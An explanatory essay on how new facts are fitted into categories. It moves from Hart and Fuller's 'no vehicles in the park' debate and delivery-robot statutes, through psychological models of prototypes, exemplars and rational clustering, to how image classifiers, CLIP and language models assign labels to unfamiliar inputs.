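# How AI systems fit new facts into categories: classification, analogy and precedent with unfamiliar inputs

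## What does it mean to fit a new fact into a category?

Categorisation means treating a particular thing as a member of a class, for example treating an animal as a dog, a payment as income, or a shape on the road as a pedestrian. Rules depend on categorisation because nobody who writes a rule can list every object and event it will cover. The writer uses general words such as "vehicle" or "employee" and leaves other people to recognise the instances. The tasks people give to artificial intelligence (AI) systems also depend on it. A program that handles refunds has to determine whether a cracked screen counts as "damage in transit" before it can apply the shop's refund policy.

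A category is a class of things that a task or rule treats alike. A norm is a rule, standard or policy about what to do with the things in a category. Category mapping is deciding which category, if any, a particular fact or object falls under. Most mappings are so easy that people don't notice making them. Mapping is harder with a novel input, one that differs from the examples or situations for which people built the system or wrote the norm.

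The best-known example is "no vehicles in the park", a rule the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made up in the 1950s. Delivery robots, small wheeled machines that carry food or parcels, are a new input for it. They mostly keep to the pavement while people monitor them remotely, according to Arlington County's *Personal Delivery Devices (PDDs) in Arlington*. In Britain, the campaign group Living Streets wants them off the pavements, as Business Matters' *Living Streets calls for ban on delivery robots as trials spread* (2026) reported in October. If one of these robots enters the park, does the rule keep it out?

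### Three steps, one of them hard

Deciding whether a delivery robot is a "vehicle" takes three steps. First, someone describes the facts: the robot has wheels and a motor, it carries property, nobody sits in it, and the *Personal delivery devices* section of the Code of Virginia allows it to travel at up to ten miles an hour on a sidewalk. Second, they decide whether "vehicle" covers something that fits this description. Third, they work out what follows from that decision.

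The description already involves some judgement, since whoever made that list included the motor and left out the colour. Still, two people can agree on every fact about the robot and disagree about whether it is a vehicle. The last step, drawing the conclusion from the rule, is trivial. Hart returned to the park rule in *The Concept of Law* (1961), where the chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* sets out the usual picture of rule-following, in which a person recognises an instance, puts it under the general heading and draws "a simple syllogistic conclusion". Here the syllogism is that the rule forbids every vehicle, the robot is a vehicle, and so the rule forbids the robot. This is valid, but it doesn't help decide whether the robot is a vehicle, because it takes that as a premise, which logic alone can't supply.

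The natural way to decide whether something is a vehicle is to define the word. The West Virginia Code's entry *Vehicle* covers any device that can carry or draw people or property on a highway, except wheelchairs and devices that run on human power or fixed rails. Wheelchairs are presumably excepted because the general wording would otherwise cover motorised ones. North Carolina's traffic law, which BikeWalk NC's *Definitions* reproduces, starts from almost the same wording, but its exemption for human power would exclude bicycles, so the drafters added that bicycles "shall be deemed vehicles". In both states somebody seems to have disliked the definition's results and changed it, so their view about wheelchairs and bicycles can't have come from the definition.

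### Core, penumbra and a truck on a pedestal

Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, used the park rule to argue that a general word needs some standard instances that nobody doubts, or people could not communicate with it. The ordinary car belongs to this core of settled meaning for "vehicle". The word also has a penumbra of debatable cases, such as bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes, which share some features with the car and lack others. Hart wrote that facts do not arrive "neatly labeled, creased, and folded", and that in the penumbra the person classifying them must make a decision that nothing dictates.

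The easy cases mattered as much to Hart's argument as the hard ones people tend to quote him for. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) identifies his opponents as the American legal realists, some of whom had looked so long at difficult appeals that they underrated how much rules settle every day. Schauer also thinks Hart's vehicle example almost certainly came from a real case, *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), about whether an aeroplane was a vehicle under a federal law against taking stolen vehicles across state lines.

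*The Concept of Law* gives two reasons why a rule-maker can't settle every case in advance. People don't know all the combinations of facts that the future will bring, and they don't fully know what they want. A council that bans vehicles has decided that quiet matters more than the convenience of motorists, but it hasn't considered whether quiet matters more than the pleasure of children with an electric toy car. When the toy car turns up, someone has to weigh those interests for the first time, and the result makes the council's aim more definite.

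Lon Fuller, Hart's opponent in the debate, challenged Hart's account of the easy cases, which Hart had thought safe. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) asked whether a Second World War truck "in perfect working order" would fall in the core or the penumbra if local patriots wanted to mount it on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. He thought that people rely on a rule's purpose even in easy cases. They don't notice because a noisy car, for example, has to stay out whether the council wanted quiet or safety, so there is no need to ask which.

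Fuller's other example, a statute that makes it an offence to sleep in a railway station, is better. The police arrest a passenger who was waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning, sitting upright and gently snoring. They also arrest a man who had settled down with a blanket and pillow but had not yet fallen asleep. Only the passenger slept, but the other man is plainly the sort of person the statute was aimed at. Fuller asked whether a judge who fined the man with the blanket and let the passenger go would be unfaithful to the law.

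Fuller's argument contains two claims, and rejecting one doesn't require rejecting the other. The bolder claim is that nobody can tell what a rule covers without knowing its purpose. Schauer rejects this, I think with good reason. The truck is a problem under the rule only because a truck *is* a vehicle. If the patriots had wanted to plant a bed of poppies, nobody would have cited the rule against them. So the words carry some meaning by themselves. The more modest claim is that purpose should prevail when it conflicts with the words. Whether it should depends on how much power a society wants to give the people who apply its rules. Schauer makes a respectable case for following the words, because it may be better to accept some bad results than to let judges and police officers rewrite rules to suit their own idea of the best outcome. Hart later conceded that a legal system could draw the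 line between core and penumbra by purpose instead of language.

Ignoring a rule's purpose entirely also causes problems. *Philosophy of Law Fall 2020* (2020), a set of course notes from Pomona College, describes a critic's example in which a checklist of features lets helicopters land in the park but keeps wheelchairs out. Anyone who wants a machine to apply a rule therefore has to give it some understanding of the rule's purpose and tell it what to do when the purpose and the wording conflict.

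### Why no definition foresees every case

Hart took part of this from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, whose broader point was not specific to law. In 1945 Waismann argued that most words for things in the world have "open texture". *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) defines a word as having open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor any other fact determines whether the word applies. Waismann's deliberately odd examples included a substance that passes every chemical test for gold but gives off a new sort of radiation, and a cat that grows to a gigantic size. Nobody has ever had to decide whether the first would still be gold or the second still a cat.

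Open texture differs from vagueness. "Tall" is vague, but people who need a sharper word can agree on a cutoff, as Shapiro and Roberts suggest, and call a man tall from 1.835 metres up. Agreeing on a cutoff doesn't work for open texture, because nobody knows beforehand where the gap will appear. The philosopher Simon Blackburn gives the example of "mother", which caused little trouble until technology allowed one woman to produce the ovum, another to carry the child and a third to raise it. *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts* (Ogleznev, 2022) similarly considers defining "vehicle" as "a machine that transports people and cargo", which works well enough for cars, buses and trucks but leaves people unsure about Segways and hoverboards.

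Some philosophers think Waismann went too far. On a common view, "gold" names a natural kind whose boundary scientists discover, nowadays by atomic number, so the strange sample has a correct label even if nobody knows it yet. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* makes the related objection that Waismann does not properly separate questions of meaning from questions of knowledge. These objections matter for gold but much less for "vehicle", because scientists can't discover what counts as a vehicle. Even where science offers a classification, people may need a different one. Shapiro and Roberts point out that cooks group tomatoes with lettuce, while biologists group them with oranges.

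Lawyers often use "open texture" more loosely. Thornton (2023), in *Closing In on Open Texture*, argues that Hart borrowed the phrase for something closer to ordinary vagueness in the law. The difference is worth keeping because, according to Schauer, the law can fail even when its language doesn't, as in cases like the memorial truck.

When an existing category doesn't settle a new case, a community can decide the case one way or the other, let the word acquire two senses, or coin a new term. American legislators coined "personal delivery device" for the robots, and then had to define how it related to the old categories. Virginia's 2017 law was the first in the country, according to FindLaw's *Should Sidewalk Robots Have Legal Rights as Pedestrians?*, and it gives a robot on the pavement the rights and responsibilities of a pedestrian. The Louisiana Legislature's *Act 437 (HB 606)* (2026)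 treats robots like pedestrians or bicyclists, with exceptions. The Texas Legislature (2019) provided that a robot "is not considered to be a vehicle", but only for one title of the state's statutes and only while its operator complies with the rules for such devices. A Texas town with its own park rule might therefore still have to decide whether a robot counts as a vehicle. In Washington, the D.C. Code's *Operation of a personal delivery device* section excludes robots from that category "notwithstanding any other law", which on its face would settle the matter there. The robots are much the same in all four places, so inspecting them would not have shown which answer each legislature would choose.

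### Four kinds of novelty

"New" covers several different situations, and they call for different handling.

- A new member of a known category. A car model that came out last month is new, but nobody at the park gate needs to think about it, any more than about the difference between a Ford and a Cadillac.
- A borderline case. Everyone knows what a bicycle is. The doubt is about where "vehicle" stops, and a more precise definition can remove it, as North Carolina's did.
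- A thing of a new kind. A delivery robot has a motor and carries goods, like a van, and uses the footpath and the crossings, like a pedestrian. Features that used to come in separate packages now come together, so the old categories give conflicting answers and someone has to choose or invent a category.
- A familiar thing in a setting that changes which features matter. The truck on its pedestal is an ordinary truck. Its engine and wheels, which normally settle the question, have stopped being relevant to quiet or safety.

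The memorial truck is probably the most deceptive case for a machine. A robot looks strange, but a system can recognise a truck correctly, with justified confidence, and still apply the rule in a way its drafters would have found absurd.

### From judges to machines

Hart used "the classifier" to mean a person, but in computing a classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a set of categories, usually after learning from labelled examples. A model's training distribution is the range and frequency of the examples it learned from. If those examples were all photographs of city streets from before 2015, they will not include delivery robots. Many models represent each input as an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that similar inputs lie close together. A language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next.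 Users can give it both the rule and the facts in ordinary words.

Two older ideas, analogy and precedent, also come up constantly. An analogy matches two situations by the relations they share, even if they look nothing alike. A precedent is a past case whose recorded decision people use to decide a new case. Hart compared precedent to a father who takes off his hat in church and tells his son that this is the right way to behave. The boy has to guess which details to copy, such as which hand to use or whether to put the hat under the seat. A rule in words ("every man must take off his hat") seems to spare him the guessing.

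Hart thought that a rule's words settle only the plain cases. In the penumbra of borderline cases, the words provide little more than the plain case as an example, and the person deciding has to ask whether the new case resembles it "sufficiently" in "relevant" respects. Applying a rule to something unforeseen is therefore much like following a precedent, and like a trained classifier generalising from its examples. An embedding provides a measure of resemblance, but not necessarily in the relevant respects. Judged by shape, for example, a delivery robot might be closer to a picnic cooler than to a van.

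### Judging the answer when there may be no right one

A machine's answer is easy to check in a core case, because people know the right answer, but in the penumbra there may not be one. If Waismann is right, neither the word nor the facts determine it. Hart said much the same about standards such as a "fair rate", where an official can find a reasonable compromise between competing interests but no uniquely correct figure. Fuller would have been more hopeful, since a rule's purpose can make one answer better than another, though in the toy car case the purpose itself is unsettled.

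One of the two standards that remain usable is agreement with informed human judgement, meaning that of people who know the facts, the norm and its purpose. The right answer then depends on whose judgement is used. Schauer recalls that umpires in baseball's two major leagues used to call strikes differently under the same written rule book, so a call that was right in one league would have been wrong in the other. Experimenters have put the park rule to both people and language models. Where informed people split almost evenly, a model's agreement with the slight majority is weak evidence that it classifies well.

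The other standard is consistency, which means giving the same answer when someone repeats the question or rewords it without changing the facts. This standard doesn't require a correct answer, so it is especially useful in the penumbra. People also want rules to be applied consistently so that they know in advance where they stand. But a program could easily be consistent without classifying well, for example by answering "vehicle" to everything, including prams and poppies.

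## How do people decide what category a new thing belongs to?

Psychologists usually study categorisation by teaching volunteers invented categories and then asking them to classify new items. Their theories differ mainly in what they suppose a person stores about a category: a definition, an average, remembered members, knowledge of how things work, or a goal. The theories largely agree about familiar items, so the choice between them matters most when an item is new.

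### Checking a definition

The oldest account, which scholars trace to Aristotle, holds that knowing a category means knowing a list of features that are each necessary and together sufficient for membership. In the textbook example, a bachelor is human, male, adult and never married. *Rethinking Hart* (Zeifert, 2020) explains that, on this account, all members belong equally, nothing belongs partly, and the boundary is rigid. A new item is then no harder to classify than an old one, provided somebody can check its features. A program made of hand-written rules categorises this way, and legislators hope for the same when they define "vehicle" in a statute.

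Few everyday words have a list of defining features. Ludwig Wittgenstein observed that games have no single feature in common, only overlapping similarities like those between members of a family. Zeifert explains that "bird" is hard to define because penguins and ostriches don't fly, kiwis barely have wings, and other animals have beaks or hatch from eggs. A zoologist could use feathers to tell birds from other living animals, but children recognize birds before anyone teaches them that rule. According to an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Wittgenstein meant that people do use definitions, but impose them when they use a word, to suit their purpose.

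### Comparing with a typical member

*Family Resemblances* (Rosch and Mervis, 1975) was the first empirical test of Wittgenstein's idea. It used six categories of twenty items each, including vehicles, fruit and furniture. Other people had already rated each item's typicality, meaning how well it fitted their idea of the category. Four hundred students then listed the attributes of some of the items. An attribute scored one point for every item in the category that had it, and an item's family resemblance was the total for all its attributes. The ranking by family resemblance closely matched the ranking by typicality, with a correlation of 0.92 for vehicles and at least 0.84 for every category.

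Raters ranked the car first among the vehicles and the lift last. Hart had put bicycles, aeroplanes and roller skates together in the penumbra of "vehicle", but the raters ranked the bicycle seventh, the aeroplane eighth and skates eighteenth.

Rosch and Mervis found that four of their six categories had only one attribute that applied to all twenty items, such as "you eat it" for fruit, and the other two had none. Yet the five most typical vehicles shared 36 attributes, while the five least typical shared two. Rosch and Mervis suspected that their volunteers kept insisting a definition must exist because people who hear "vehicle" think of cars, trucks and buses, which do have a lot in common. In later experiments they made up categories of letter strings so that they could control how much the items overlapped. People learned the strings with the most family resemblance more easily, identified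 them faster and rated them as more typical.

Many psychologists concluded that people store a prototype of each category, a summary such as the average of its members, and assign a new item to the category whose prototype it most resembles. On this account, a delivery robot is a poor example of a vehicle but perhaps still a vehicle, since it has wheels and a motor and carries things. The engineering counterpart is the nearest-centroid classifier, which averages the training examples in each category and assigns an input to the category with the closest average.

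The prototype account also explains why people are inconsistent about borderline items. As items become less typical, people start to doubt whether they belong to the category, and someone may count a rug as furniture one day and not the next, according to the textbook chapter *Nature of Categories*. A machine that copied human judgement perfectly would therefore classify borderline items inconsistently too.

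But typicality isn't the same as membership. A penguin is a bad example of a bird but is still a bird. In *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality*, Nosofsky reanalysed an experiment by Lyle Bourne that shows the difference. Volunteers learned a category of geometric figures in which a figure with exactly one of two features always belonged. In one version, a figure with both features belonged three times out of four. By the end of training, people accepted the one-feature figures almost every time and the two-feature figures only 79% of the time. But when Bourne asked which was the better example of the category, they chose the two-feature figure 71% of the time. So it isn't safe to treat a high typicality score as a high probability of membership.

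### Comparing with remembered members

In *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, Medin and Schaffer (1978) proposed that people can classify a new item without a summary of the category. They remember individual members, called exemplars, and the new item reminds them of the ones most like it. Medin and Schaffer described this as "a device for reasoning by analogy".

Their main assumption is that people score each feature from 0 (nothing alike) to 1 (identical) and multiply the scores to get the overall similarity of two things. One serious mismatch can therefore outweigh any amount of agreement. A shop mannequin has the shape, size and clothes of a person, but people don't classify it as one, because its score for being alive is close to 0, which brings the product close to 0 too. If people added the scores instead, they would judge the mannequin to be mostly human.

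Multiplication also implies that one or two very close matches count for more than many moderate ones, and Medin and Schaffer designed an experiment to test this. Thirty-two volunteers learned by trial and error to sort nine cards into categories A and B. The figures on the cards varied in colour, form, size and number. One A card matched the typical A card on three of these four features, and another matched it on only two. If people add up matches to a prototype, the three-feature card should be easier to learn. But that card also differed by a single feature from two of the B cards, while the less typical card differed by a single feature from two other A cards and from no B cards. People made an average of 4.9 errors on the more typical card and 3.3 on the less typical one, as the exemplar theory predicts. In a test after the training, the difference was in the same direction but not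 statistically significant. Only 19 of the volunteers ever sorted all nine cards without a mistake, which suggests that the task was much less natural than learning to recognise dogs.

The exemplar theory can also explain evidence that seemed to require prototypes. When people learn distorted versions of a pattern, they classify the original, which they have never seen, about as well as the versions they practised on. Several days later, their accuracy has fallen more for the practised versions than for the original. Medin and Schaffer pointed out that the original resembles many of the stored versions, all of which help people classify it. They treated forgetting as a blurring that makes everything in memory look more alike. In one of their calculations, raising the similarity score for a mismatched feature from 0.10 to 0.40 lowers predicted accuracy from 91% to 63% for a practised item,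 but only to 69% for a new item that closely resembles two practised ones.

Robert Nosofsky extended the theory to features that vary continuously, such as size. In his generalized context model, the probability that a person puts item x in category A is

P(A | x) = (summed similarity of x to A's exemplars) ÷ (summed similarity of x to all exemplars)

where similarity = exp(−c × distance).

The constant c sets how quickly similarity decreases with distance. *Stimulus Generalization and Representation in Adaptive Network Models of Category Learning* reports that studies of generalisation and of categorisation have both given considerable support to an exponential decrease.

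Suppose items vary along a single scale and c is 1. Category A has exemplars at 0 and 8, category B has exemplars at 5 and 6, and a new item is at 8.5.

| Exemplar | Category | Distance from 8.5 | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 8.5 | 0.0002 |
| 8 | A | 0.5 | 0.6065 |
| 5 | B | 3.5 | 0.0302 |
| 6 | B | 2.5 | 0.0821 |

The prototypes are the averages, 4 for A and 5.5 for B. A prototype model assigns the new item to B because it is nearer to B's prototype. In the exemplar model, the new item's similarities to A's exemplars add up to 0.607, and its similarities to all four exemplars add up to 0.719, which gives A a probability of about 84%. Nearly all of A's total comes from the one exemplar at 8. A person who had seen that exemplar would probably find A the natural answer, though someone who regarded it as an outlier might not.

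Exemplar models work for natural categories as well as simplified laboratory ones. In *Tests of an exemplar-memory model of classification learning*, Nosofsky, Sanders and McDaniel taught novices to sort pictures of rocks into geologists' categories, and a fairly simple version of the model gave a good overall account of how the novices classified them. The most similar methods in computing are nearest-neighbour classifiers, which look up the stored examples most like the input. Kruschke's *ALCOVE* turned the psychological theory into a neural network related to radial basis function networks, in which each unit responds most strongly to inputs near a particular point.

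### An item far from everything

If the new item moves from 8.5 to 100, common sense suggests that it may be neither an A nor a B, but the exemplar model still gives A a probability of about 84%. All four exemplars lie on the same side of the item, so every extra unit of distance shrinks all four similarities by the same proportion, and the division cancels this out. The summed similarity, meanwhile, drops from 0.72 to about 10⁻⁴⁰. The answer would be worse if similarity faded faster with distance. If it depended on the square of the distance, the exemplar at 8 would outweigh the others so heavily that the model would be practically certain of A.

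This is a forced choice, meaning that the only permitted answers are the listed categories. The formula compares the item's similarity to A with its similarity to B, and discards the information about how little it resembles either. Nosofsky proposed that people classify by relative similarity but judge whether they have seen something before by total similarity, which acts as a feeling of familiarity. An item that closely resembles neither category can therefore be easy to classify and still seem new.

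Nosofsky tested the idea against the results of an older experiment, in which people learned which of two clubs imaginary individuals belonged to from their age, education and marital status. The volunteers were most confident when classifying the typical member of each club, whom they had never seen, but were most confident of having seen certain individuals that had come up often. Psychologists had taken this as a sign that people store both individual cases and something more abstract. Nosofsky's model, which had one adjustable number, predicted the order of both sets of judgements closely, with rank correlations of 0.95 for classification and 0.94 for recognition.

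A forced choice can also hide the difference between fitting either category and fitting neither. Some individuals could belong to either club, and others had a feature that ruled out both. For one example of each kind, the model assigned the same 50% probability to each club.

Medin and Schaffer asked their volunteers to say "new" when they saw a new card and then to name a category for it. The volunteers usually didn't notice that a card was new, and in the nine-card experiment they mistook 87% of the new cards for old ones. Those cards only recombined familiar colours, forms and sizes, so the result doesn't mean that people would overlook something very strange.

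### Opening a new category

The psychologist John Anderson started from a different question, which was how an ideal statistician would group things in order to predict their features. In his rational model of categorization, a learner sorts items into clusters as they arrive, and each new item can join an existing cluster or start one of its own. Before the learner looks at the item's features, the probability that it starts a new cluster is

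(1 − c) ÷ ((1 − c) + cn)

where n is the number of items so far. Here c is the coupling probability, the chance that any two items belong to the same cluster, and has nothing to do with the c in Nosofsky's formula. With c at 0.5 and four items already seen, the probability of a new cluster is 0.5 ÷ 2.5, or 0.2. After a hundred items it is about 0.01, so an experienced learner expects few surprises. The probability of joining an existing cluster grows with the number of items already in it.

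The learner then combines these starting probabilities with the features. Suppose that in the earlier example the items at 5 and 6 form one cluster, and the items at 0 and 8 each have their own. Anderson's assumptions are more elaborate, but to keep the arithmetic easy, suppose that members of a cluster become exponentially rarer with distance from its average, and that a new cluster could lie anywhere from 0 to 200. The probability of belonging to a new cluster is then a little over 1% for the item at 8.5 and almost exactly 100% for the item at 100.

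In Anderson's model, a category's name is just another feature to predict (MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, 2004). So if the model must choose A or B for the item at 100, the new cluster provides no evidence about names, and the model splits its prediction almost evenly instead of giving one name 84%.

Ten items can be grouped in 115,975 ways, so a learner who considered every possible grouping would soon be overwhelmed. Sanborn, Griffiths and Navarro (2010), in *Rational approximations to rational models*, therefore looked for shortcuts that people might plausibly use. One shortcut, which keeps a single guess about the grouping and updates it as each item arrives, described human judgements well. They also connected Anderson's model to nonparametric Bayesian statistics, whose clustering programs don't fix the number of groups in advance. These programs are the nearest machine equivalent.

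SUSTAIN, a model by Love, Medin and Gureckis, starts with a simple grouping and adds a cluster after a surprise, such as a teacher's correction that a bat is a mammal and not a bird. In Anderson's model, the features of the item at 100 are enough on their own to prompt a new cluster. This matters when someone meets a strange object and has no teacher around.

*A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (2026) proposes a rival model that explains three classic experiments, published between 1977 and 1998, at least as well as the context model and Anderson's model do. When several theories fit the same few experiments this closely, those experiments give little basis for choosing among them. Less familiar test items would probably help more, since the exemplar model and Anderson's model make different predictions about them.

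### Similar in what respect?

Prototype and exemplar models both rely on similarity, which the philosopher Nelson Goodman thought explained nothing by itself. Any two things are alike in some respects and unlike in others. In his example of luggage at an airport, an onlooker may group the bags by shape and colour, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers care about who owns them and where they are going. Goodman argued that calling two bags similar means nothing until somebody specifies the relevant respects, and that the word "similar" is then redundant because the shared weight or destination already explains the grouping.

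Modellers reply that they do specify the respects in which things are compared, by giving each feature an attention weight. Suppose a delivery robot differs from a picnic cooler by 1 unit in shape and 4 in how it moves, and from a van by 4 units in shape and none in how it moves. For the same robot and the same stored examples, Nosofsky's formula with c = 1 gives "van" a probability of about 5% if all the attention is on shape, 62% if it is divided equally, and 98% if it is all on movement, with "cooler" getting the rest.

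Learners can pick up such weights from feedback. Someone who suspects that all the red cards belong to A will pay close attention to colour and remember little about size. Hahn et al. (2003) think the best answer to critics like Goodman is the success of theories that state an explicit measure of similarity and then predict what people do. This is a fair answer to the charge that similarity is empty, but it helps less with a novel case. People learned their weights from old examples, and the new case may be difficult because of a feature that never mattered before, such as the memorial truck's pedestal.

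Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993) gave a different reply in *Respects for Similarity*. They argued that comparing two things helps to select the respects in which they are compared. Comparing the robot with a van, for example, draws attention to its cargo, while comparing it with a pedestrian draws attention to the pavement they share. Gentner's work on analogy develops this idea into a theory of how people line up the relations in two situations, but the theory leaves open which comparison a person should make.

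### Asking what would explain it

Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin, a co-founder of exemplar theory, argued in 1985 that people use background knowledge to decide which similarities matter. They thought categories are coherent because people have theories about the world, including what causes what and which features are important. If a man at a party jumps into the swimming pool with his clothes on, the other guests may well decide that he is drunk. They can do this without having stored "jumps into pools" as a feature of drunk people or remembering anyone else who did it, because drunkenness would explain what he did.

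The theory-theory of concepts was attractive partly because prototype theory had made the mind look passive. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Theory-Theory of Concepts*, prototype theory held that stored concepts adjust themselves to new stimuli and respond to resemblance, which left little room for reflection or active revision.

The best-known evidence comes from a 1989 study in which Lance Rips asked people to imagine a round object about three inches across, between the size of a quarter and that of a pizza. They tended to say it was more similar to the quarter but more likely to be a pizza, presumably because they knew that pizzas vary in size and quarters don't. Edward Smith and Steven Sloman later repeated the study and found this difference only when people had to think aloud and were given a bare description of the object. So people can use background knowledge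 to categorize things, but they may fall back on similarity when nothing prompts them to think further.

This account predicts that people will put a new item in the category that best explains its features, even if the item looks like nothing they have seen. Diagnostic programs that contain a model of causes and effects similarly look for the fault that would produce the observed symptoms. The weakness is that a theory can give bad guidance if it is wrong, and people may have no theory at all. Goodman's complaint that similarity becomes superfluous also has some merit here, since the explanation in the swimming pool example determines the category with almost no help from similarity.

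### Asking what the category is for

Some categories are defined by a purpose rather than by a shared look or a theory. Lawrence Barsalou studied the ones people make up as they need them, such as things to sell at a garage sale. An old lamp, a bicycle and a box of records have little in common except that their owner wants to get rid of them. People still consider some members better examples than others, as they do with fruit or furniture.

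Barsalou found that an item's resemblance to the average member helped predict how typical people found it in ordinary categories, but not in goal-derived ones such as foods to eat on a diet. In goal-derived categories, typicality depended on how close the item came to an ideal and how often people thought they encountered it as a member of the category. The ideal diet food has zero calories, though few foods do. Ideals also influence ordinary categories, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, which gives the example of vegetables, where the ideal is to be as nutritious as possible.

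This account predicts that a new food with no calories would immediately be an excellent member of the diet food category, even if it tasted and looked like nothing else on the shelf. A model that compared it with the average diet food, or with remembered ones, could easily reject it. The closest machine equivalent is a planning program that scores each option by how well it would achieve a stated objective.

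Fuller's approach to the park rule treats "vehicle" rather like one of Barsalou's categories. If the rule's goal is quiet, whether a delivery robot counts as a vehicle depends on how much noise it makes. But if the goal were the only test, a brass band would also count, even though nobody would call it a vehicle.

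## How do trained classifiers and language models assign a category?

Most programs that assign categories today learned to do it from data, so nobody had to define "vehicle" for them. They differ in where their list of categories comes from and in what they compare a new input with.

### Scoring a fixed list of labels

The developers of a standard image classifier fix its list of labels before training. Suppose the labels are "car", "bicycle" and "pedestrian". The network first turns the pixels of a photograph into features, which are numbers that measure such things as edges, textures and wheel-like shapes. It then computes a score for each label by multiplying every feature by that label's weight for it and adding up the results. Finally, the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities:

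P(label) = exp(that label's score) ÷ (sum of exp(score) for all labels)

If the scores are 2 for car, 1 for bicycle and 0 for pedestrian, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by that total gives about 67%, 24% and 9%.

During training, the program compares these probabilities with the label a person gave the photograph and adjusts the weights slightly to make that label more probable. After training, the classifier no longer needs the photographs.

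The percentages depend only on the differences between the scores, so scores of −8, −9 and −10 would give the same three percentages. The division in the exemplar model similarly hides how little an item resembles anything. The network therefore has to label a delivery robot as a car, a bicycle or a pedestrian. To add a fourth label, the developers have to collect labelled pictures of robots and retrain at least the last part of the network.

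### Looking up the nearest examples

A nearest-neighbour classifier stores an embedding of each labelled example. When a new input arrives, the classifier computes its embedding, finds the closest stored ones (five, say) and chooses the most common label among them. Adding a category is easy because a few stored examples are enough. But the result depends heavily on which similarities the embedding reflects.

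Language models produce embeddings that work well for categorising, at least with familiar things. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took embeddings from LLaMA3-70B, an open language model, as it read descriptions of everyday objects. Assigning each object to the category with the closest prototype, such as animals or food, matched human labels 91% of the time. The figure was 78% for FastText, an older method that gives every word one fixed embedding. Comparing objects with individual examples instead of prototypes worked about as well, so the choice between the prototype and exemplar theories from psychology made little practical difference here.

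### Matching a picture to a name

CLIP, a system from OpenAI, can assign images to a category without labelled examples of it. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained one network to embed images and another to embed text, using 400 million images and their accompanying text from the internet. Each training step adjusted both networks so that each image's embedding moved closer to that of its own text and further from those of the other texts in the batch. To classify a picture, a user types a list of category names, and the program picks the name whose embedding is closest to the picture's.

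CLIP matched the accuracy of ResNet-50, an established classifier, on the standard ImageNet test without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images on which ResNet-50 was trained. A user can add a category such as "delivery robot" by typing its name. But CLIP still chooses from the list it is given, so someone has to think of the right category and include it.

The category CLIP assigns depends heavily on the list of labels it is given. Radford and colleagues gave it photographs of faces and a list that combined descriptions of race and gender with labels such as "criminal" and "animal". CLIP put 35% of the children aged three to nine into the crime-related or non-human categories. Adding the label "child" reduced this to 4.3%, with the same pictures and network. In another test, CLIP chose the right caption for 91.8% of images from security cameras. Its accuracy dropped to 51.1% when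 the options included a nearly correct caption, such as one that described a car park with a red car instead of a white one.

Later systems such as *SigLIP 2* (2025) and *Perception Encoder* (2025) match images to text more accurately, and many chatbots that accept pictures use them to process images. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) ranks combinations of an image network and a language model, and the top nine all use SigLIP 2.

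These chatbots can also name what they see in their own words, but this doesn't always help. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) compared free naming with choosing from a list of labels on 31,250 ImageNet pictures. LLaVA-OV scored 43% when the prompt contained the list, and 62% when it answered freely and a program matched its answer to the nearest label on the list. It did worse with the list partly because it often ignored the labels and used a name of its own, which counted as wrong. InternVL3.5 did slightly better with the list, at 64% against 59%.

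### Giving a language model the definition

A user can give a language model a definition of "vehicle", describe the robot and ask whether it is a vehicle. The model splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each an embedding. Each layer updates these embeddings with information from other tokens, so that the one for "robot" comes to reflect the motor and wheels mentioned nearby. The model then computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, including "yes" and "no", and softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. Many current models write out some reasoning before they answer, and this text becomes part of the input they use to produce the answer.

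A language model can therefore answer "it depends", unless the prompt demands a single label. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) argues that even a detailed rubric leaves borderline cases. When a model has to pick a label for one of these cases, it makes a value judgement that then appears to follow from the rubric. A reader who sees only the label can't tell that the case was in what Hart calls the penumbra.

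Language models are good at naming a thing from its description. Xu and colleagues gave LLaMA3-70B definitions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and checked whether it produced the intended word. It did so 80% of the time after one worked example and 89% after 24. They then added a false example that paired the description being tested with a meaningless label. When this was the only example, the model repeated that label. As they added correct examples about other objects, the model gave the right word more often.

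### Copying an example or following a rule

The planted example shows that a model can reach an answer either by reusing a similar example or by working out what the examples have in common. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, borrowed a method from psychology to tell the two apart. Exemplar-based generalisation relies on overall similarity to known examples, while rule-based generalisation relies on the fewest features that explain the labels. Suppose a system has seen how a park treats three objects and has to classify a fourth:

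| Object | Label |
|---|---|
| Red, with a motor | Banned |
| Blue, with a motor | Banned |
| Blue, without a motor | Allowed |
| Red, without a motor | ? |

The simplest rule is that motors are banned, so the fourth object is allowed. Judged by similarity, the object is equally close to both categories, because it has the same colour as a banned object and, like an allowed one, has no motor.

*Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of this form on small transformers, the type of network behind language models. Some networks learned the examples during training, which stored them in the networks' weights, and these networks always followed the rule. Others received the examples only in context, meaning along with the question, and split their answers evenly between the two labels. The difference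 matters to a company that wants a chatbot to learn its refund categories, because it can either train the model further or paste examples into the prompt.

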